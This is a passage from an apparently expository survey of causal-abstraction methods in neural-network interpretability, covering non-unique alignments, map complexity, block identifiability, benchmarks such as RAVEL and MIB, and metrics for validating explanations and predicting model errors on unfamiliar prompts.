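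Researchers who used probes had the same debate several years earlier, because a complicated probe can memorise labels. Some measured how well a probe could learn arbitrary labels, as a control. Others reported accuracy at each level of complexity, or counted the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors together. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved, and recommend deciding case by case. Counting bits puts complexity and accuracy on one scale, but the number of bits depends on the chosen way of describing a map.

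Until someone finds a principled way to penalize a map's complexity, comparisons are more informative than single scores. Researchers can fit the same kind of map, with the same training, to an untrained copy of the network and to a rival algorithm. For the networks with known algorithms, the right algorithm scored 25 to 35 points higher than its rival under a linear map, but almost the same under a non-linear one. The gap under the linear map is evidence about which algorithm the network implements, while the near-tie under the non-linear map suggests that the map is flexible enough to fit either algorithm.

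### Several algorithms for one network

Even the strictest map doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Suppose a network that handles objects coded as 0 or 1 has a layer with four neurons that copy the four objects, and its later layers answer "same" when the number of 1s is even. We can group neurons 1 and 2 for one variable and neurons 3 and 4 for the other, which gives the usual algorithm. But we can also group 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, or 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. All three alignments use whole neurons and score 100% on every swap.

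Each algorithm correctly predicts what happens when we change its own pairs of neurons. They conflict only as claims about which objects the network compares first, because the network hasn't compared anything yet in the copying layer. The first hidden layer of the thirteen-neuron network does compare objects, and there the usual algorithm scores 100% while the other two can't exceed 53%. Testing a layer after the comparison can therefore distinguish between the algorithms when testing the copying layer can't.

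More varied inputs would also help, because with three shapes the pairings no longer always give the same answer. For (triangle, triangle, square, pentagon), the usual algorithm returns False because only the first pair matches. Pairing the first object with the third and the second with the fourth gives two mismatches, so the result is True.

Non-uniqueness can be harmless when one algorithm is a coarser version of another, as in the two accounts of how Alpaca checks a price against its limits. But the problem is wider than that. In 2025 work summarised by Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several subspaces of it. The explanation is therefore not identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that even unlimited data from the tests wouldn't single one out.

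One response is to ask the easier question of whether two models use the same algorithm, without identifying that algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour under study. If a model's activations resemble the other model's at least as closely as they resemble those of its own variants, the two models probably use the same algorithm. Their score runs from 0, when the models are easy to tell apart, to 1, when they are indistinguishable.

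The score was tested on 600 small transformers that detect whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. The average was only 0.01 between sorting and counting models but 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms, so the score also reflected partial similarity. On the task with two names, the score averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

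This removes the need to choose among algorithms that fit equally well, but the dilemma about maps remains. Sun and Toneva measure resemblance by how well a linear function can turn one model's activations into the other's. They also need to know beforehand which parts of a model are irrelevant to the task.

### Inputs that always vary together

The range of inputs is another source of ambiguity. Suppose a network that assesses loans receives an applicant's income from two forms. It copies the figure from the first form into a middle neuron, bases its decision on that neuron, and ignores the second form. The two figures agree in all the available data.

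Suppose someone proposes an algorithm that reads the second form instead. It predicts every decision correctly. It also passes every interchange intervention on the middle neuron, because that neuron always contains the figure that appears on both forms. By the usual definition, the algorithm is a valid abstraction for these inputs, even though it has the wrong form as the cause. Testing it on just one applicant who corrects only the second form would refute it.

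We could defend the algorithm by adding the condition that the two forms agree. Explanations limited to typical inputs are often useful, and this condition makes the predictions accurate, but it doesn't make the second form a cause of the decision. The problem arises because the permitted interventions never set one form without the other, so a better remedy is to include some inputs on which the forms differ, even if such inputs never occur in practice.

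No finite set of tests removes the problem entirely, because a network could always contain a rule that applies only to an input outside the set, such as one particular income. We need some reason to think that networks don't usually work like that, and causal abstraction doesn't provide one.

### Changes that leave an abstraction intact

If some maps destroy the meaning of an explanation, it is useful to know which ones are harmless. This matters in practice because two training runs may store a concept in the same number of coordinates but arrange it differently within them. Some learning methods guarantee only that each block of coordinates contains the right information, a property called block identifiability. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, October 2026) works out when this guarantee is enough to preserve the explanation's meaning.

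Their theorem takes a division of the coordinates into blocks, one for each high-level variable, and identifies which invertible changes of representation preserve all the constructive abstractions that use those blocks. We may change each block internally in any invertible way, linear or not, and then rearrange the coordinates, as long as we update the alignment to match. Any change that mixes blocks destroys at least one abstraction.

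A layer with two coordinates shows how mixing causes problems. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, and let each be its own block. We replace them with y1, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 otherwise, and y2, which equals x2. This loses no information, because x1 is 1 exactly when y1 and y2 differ. But we now need both coordinates to find x1, and setting x1 to 0 now means copying y2 into y1 instead of fixing y1 at a chosen value.

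Some mixing is harmless for a particular abstraction. Suppose the first block contains the objects x1 and x2, the second contains x3 and x4, and the abstraction keeps only whether each pair matches. Flipping both x1 and x2 whenever x3 is 1 mixes the blocks but doesn't change whether the first pair matches. The guarantee fails only for abstractions that keep more detail about the first block.

This suggests that linearity may be the wrong requirement. The map in the proof by Sutter and colleagues causes problems because it mixes the whole input into every coordinate, whereas a non-linear change inside a block causes none. But Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks and the abstraction as given. If someone used a far-fetched map to define the blocks, the theorem's guarantee covers that abstraction just as well as a sensible one.

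They also tried transferring interventions between separately trained models. They trained autoencoders on artificial data made from two pairs of factors, found the block for each concept in one model, and translated edits of that block into the other models. Only four of the ten other models reconstructed the data well enough to include. In those four, the edited outputs had a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. The autoencoders' design matched how the data was generated, and the researchers used labelled examples to find the concepts, so we don't yet know whether edits would transfer as well between language models.

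## Comparing methods on known answers and new inputs

A flexible map or a hidden pathway can produce a high IIA, so a high IIA does not show that the method is sound. The most direct check is to try the method on a system whose algorithm we already know.

### Networks built around an algorithm

Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a network so that it encodes a variable in a location chosen in advance. DAS instead searches for the directions that encode the variable in an unchanged network. To build B1 into two chosen neurons, for example, a researcher performs interchange interventions on them and adjusts the network's weights to make the algorithm's answers more probable.

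A compiler called Tracr translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, without any training. We therefore know what every part does, but the result looks less like an ordinary network.

Mueller and colleagues trained a network to contain a known circuit for the John and Mary task, following InterpBench, a 2024 collection of such networks. They used it to test methods that search for circuits by scoring every connection. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a connection in the real circuit outranks one outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They also ran the methods on GPT-2 and measured how far the circuits' behaviour was from the full model's.

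| Method | AUC on the known circuit | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimates, averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimates, averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Similarity between vectors, without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Swapping each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Swapping each connection in turn did best on GPT-2 and worst on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this slow method was run on too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time misjudges the effect of removing many together. Both problems would also apply to GPT-2, so they don't fully explain the reversal. Results from a single network are also noisy, as the 0.44 for random scores suggests. But the table is still evidence that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well even when the method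 used to find it is poor at identifying the true connections.

### Which measures recognise a broken explanation

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than thirty measures of causal abstraction could distinguish sound explanations from broken ones. They used ten simulated systems, including a gas of colliding particles, a population of predators and prey, a 1970s microprocessor and a transformer compiled with Tracr. Each system had an accepted higher-level explanation, and they wrote broken versions of it.

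Measures that compare outputs, sensitivity to inputs or the information in internal states were unreliable. Measures of causal abstraction were best at distinguishing sound explanations from broken ones, and they applied to the most systems.

A harder test used six small systems in which the broken explanation looked right on ordinary runs. IIA caught two of the six errors. The researchers' own measure, causal abstraction error (CAE), caught them all. In the notation of the central condition, it is

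CAE = average of D(τ(Solve(L_i)), Solve(H_ω(i)))

where D is the distance between the two sides. IIA copies activations from real runs, whereas CAE sets variables to randomly chosen values. It also adds noise to the variables that the explanation leaves out, to check that they have no effect.

| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE without the noise | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a variable that scales the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
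| It omits a backup route to the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| An intermediate variable has the wrong value | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The output depends on a step that has no effect on it | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The rule is wrong for a value that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The output ignores a step that does affect it | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Some of these errors are debatable. In the third case, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and z = 2m/3 + 3. Copying m from a run with x = 5 gives z = 13 in both, so IIA detects no error. CAE detects one because setting m to 6 gives z = 9 in the system and z = 7 in the explanation. But the two match exactly if the system's m is multiplied by 1.5 to get the explanation's m. The error is in how values are translated between the two, which IIA doesn't require anyone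 to specify.

The IIA results in the last two rows are the opposite of what the usual definition of IIA should give, so the study presumably uses a different one. In the last row, copying m from another run changes the system's output but not the explanation's, so the usual version should catch the error. In the row above, copying from real runs can never produce the value in question, so the usual version should miss the error. The usual version would also catch two of the six errors, but a different pair.

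About 30 interventions were enough to expose most broken explanations. The number needed depends on how rarely the explanation is wrong. In an experiment with Tracr, the compiled transformers gave the rank of each item in a list, and the broken explanation was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. In a list of ten, that happens a tenth of the time, so 29 random lists have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. As expected, the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. Finding an error that affects one input in a million would take millions of random tests, however small the network.

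CAE is harder to use on a language model than IIA is, because it needs a translation from each value of a variable back to suitable activations, and researchers rarely have one. Its noise can also trigger dormant pathways, so some of the faults it finds may never matter on real inputs. As Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, it tests a given translation but doesn't rule out far-fetched ones.

### RAVEL's two scores

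Nobody knows the true algorithm of a large language model, so benchmarks compare methods by having each one look for the same variables and testing the results with the same swaps. RAVEL, by Huang and colleagues, covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It includes 3,552 cities, each with six attributes, such as continent and language.

The "cause" score measures whether a swap changes the attribute it should. If the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source mentions Tokyo, swapping the continent feature should change "Europe" to "Asia". The "isolation" score measures whether the same swap leaves other attributes alone, so that the model still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The final score is the average of the two. These are the results for Llama2-7B:

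| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task neuron masks | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Neuron masks | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |

A swap that does nothing never disturbs the other attributes, so its isolation score is 100% and its average is at least 50%. The sparse autoencoder and principal components did worse than this baseline, the probe and the ordinary neuron masks did about as well, and only the two versions of DAS did clearly better.

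The average can also hide a failure. If only 14% of a method's swaps changed the target attribute as intended but none disturbed the other attributes, the method would still average 57%, about what ordinary DAS scored above. The two scores are therefore more informative separately.

### The ranking on MIB

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes part of RAVEL alongside arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the John and Mary task. It compares DAS with masks that select from neurons, principal components or SAE features. The table gives the IIA in Gemma-2 2B as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

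| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, colour questions | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Letter of the answer, colour questions | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| City's continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
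| City's country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| City's language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Carried one in addition | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS has the highest average in every row except addition, where no method works well. SAE features are never better than neurons on average. Averaging over layers exaggerates some of the gaps, because a method scores higher when it finds a variable in many places. If we only want one good location for the answer's letter, copying the whole vector in the best layer succeeds every time.

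DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the same kind of swaps used to score it. An SAE is trained on ordinary text, without information about which variable researchers will look for. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as a target for unsupervised methods.

MIB compares SAE features and neurons more fairly than RAVEL did, because it trains the masks for both on the same swaps. RAVEL trained the neuron masks on swaps but chose SAE features by how well they predicted an attribute.

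Part of the SAEs' deficit may come from the choice of features. Swapping every SAE feature would transfer everything except the reconstruction error, so a well-trained mask should do about as well as copying the whole vector. In the best layer, the SAE masks scored 12 points lower than copying the whole vector on the colour questions and 4 points lower on the science questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists 110 training examples for the colour questions and 2,251 for the easier set of science questions used here, so the colour masks may have had too little training data.

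These benchmarks are good evidence that current dictionaries add little when someone has already named the variable. They don't test whether a dictionary can suggest variables that nobody has thought of, which is its main purpose.

In the shared task, one team later improved on DAS for Llama-3.1 8B by adding a non-linear step during training. This raised the average score for a city's continent from 75% to 84%, for its country from 58% to 70% and for its language from 63% to 72%. The simplest version, which only squashed large values, did about as well as one with an extra trained network. The non-linear step did not help with the carried one, scoring 53% against 54% for DAS. The organisers' warning about non-linear maps applies to these gains, and they want more controls before anyone credits the features to the model. Work in 2026 has used the same tasks mainly to speed up the search or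 to study where alignments fail.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation of how a network gets its answers right should help us predict when the network will get them wrong. Geiger and colleagues argued on philosophical grounds for judging explanations by such predictions. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this approach on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

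They used five tasks: the price-range task, the John and Mary task, facts from RAVEL, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and an instruction-following task called UnlearnHP. For each task, they used ordinary prompts to locate variables from a known or partly known algorithm in the model. They then made the prompts unfamiliar without changing the task, for example by adding typos, changing the currency format or rephrasing the question. They wanted to predict which of the model's answers would be right, using test sets in which half the answers were right.

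They compared four kinds of predictor:

- **Confidence** is the probability the model gives to its own answer.
- **A correctness probe** is a linear classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers.
- **Counterfactual simulation** copies the variable from the new prompt into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. It predicts a right answer if the model then usually gives the output that the algorithm calls for.
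- **Value probing** trains a classifier to read the variable's value from its subspace, and uses the classifier's certainty as the prediction.

Counterfactual simulation can be used without the correct answer to the new prompt, because the variable's expected value can be computed from the prompt or from the model's own answer. The method then tests whether the activations carry that value reliably into other contexts.

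On ordinary prompts, it had no consistent advantage. A correctness probe at the last token of the prompt had an AUC of 0.96 on the price task, against 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. The difference appeared on unfamiliar prompts:

| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Correctness probe (last token) | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price task, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
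| John and Mary task, another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, new worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased template | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Changing the currency format cut the probe's AUC from 0.96 to 0.63, so the probe had presumably relied on something specific to the original prompts. On rephrased versions of the John and Mary task, the probe scored 0.44, worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods.

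The gains were smallest where the algorithm was least complete. MMLU questions range from law to algebra and share little beyond the multiple-choice format, so a variable for the answer's position leaves out most of the computation needed to answer them. On ordinary MMLU prompts, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation, at 0.81 against 0.79. Value probing took less compute because it doesn't need repeated runs, but it was usually less accurate.

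The good results also depend on knowing which part of the output matters, such as "yes" or "no", which the version in the table picks out. A simpler version that compares the first few tokens scored only 0.62 on the new currency format, no better than the other methods.

This is still some of the best evidence that a causal alignment has practical value, because the new prompts were not used to find it. But counterfactual simulation reruns the model many times, and answers that stay the same across different contexts may tend to be right for reasons unrelated to the mechanism. The main comparison has no baseline that uses the same number of runs on, say, paraphrases of the question. Such a baseline would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the mechanism.

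Features with higher IIA mostly predicted correctness better, until IIA approached 1. Some features in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. For instance, reading B1 from the first hidden layer of the thirteen-neuron network would not reveal a fault in the second. When two locations have similar IIAs, the researchers therefore recommend the one that better predicts the model's mistakes.

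### Matching the claim to the evidence

A high AUC, a high IIA and a successful ablation support different conclusions. In a position paper from February 2026, Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because researchers draw conclusions that their kind of evidence can't support. They sort causal questions into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

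1. **Association:** does this activation vary with refusal?
2. **Intervention:** does changing this activation change how often the model refuses?
3. **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, where the model complied with a harmful request, would changing the activation have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level does not by itself justify a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues give three examples of common mismatches:

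| What researchers did | What they often conclude | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a sparse autoencoder | Its features are the model's own concepts | A sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations well |
| Wrote a description of a feature | The feature represents the concept described | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text |
| Ablated a circuit | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | This ablation changes the behaviour on the prompts tested |

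They place all three conclusions at the third level and say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. For neural networks, this seems too pessimistic in one respect. We can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and see whether the model refuses, whereas we can't rerun a patient's life without a drug. The hard part is describing the change in human terms, such as "if the model had recognised the request as harmful", because that depends on an alignment that other evidence has to support.

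Their second requirement is to state which explanations the evidence cannot distinguish. For example, if every positive review in a dataset is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, the dataset cannot distinguish a feature for sentiment from a feature for topic.
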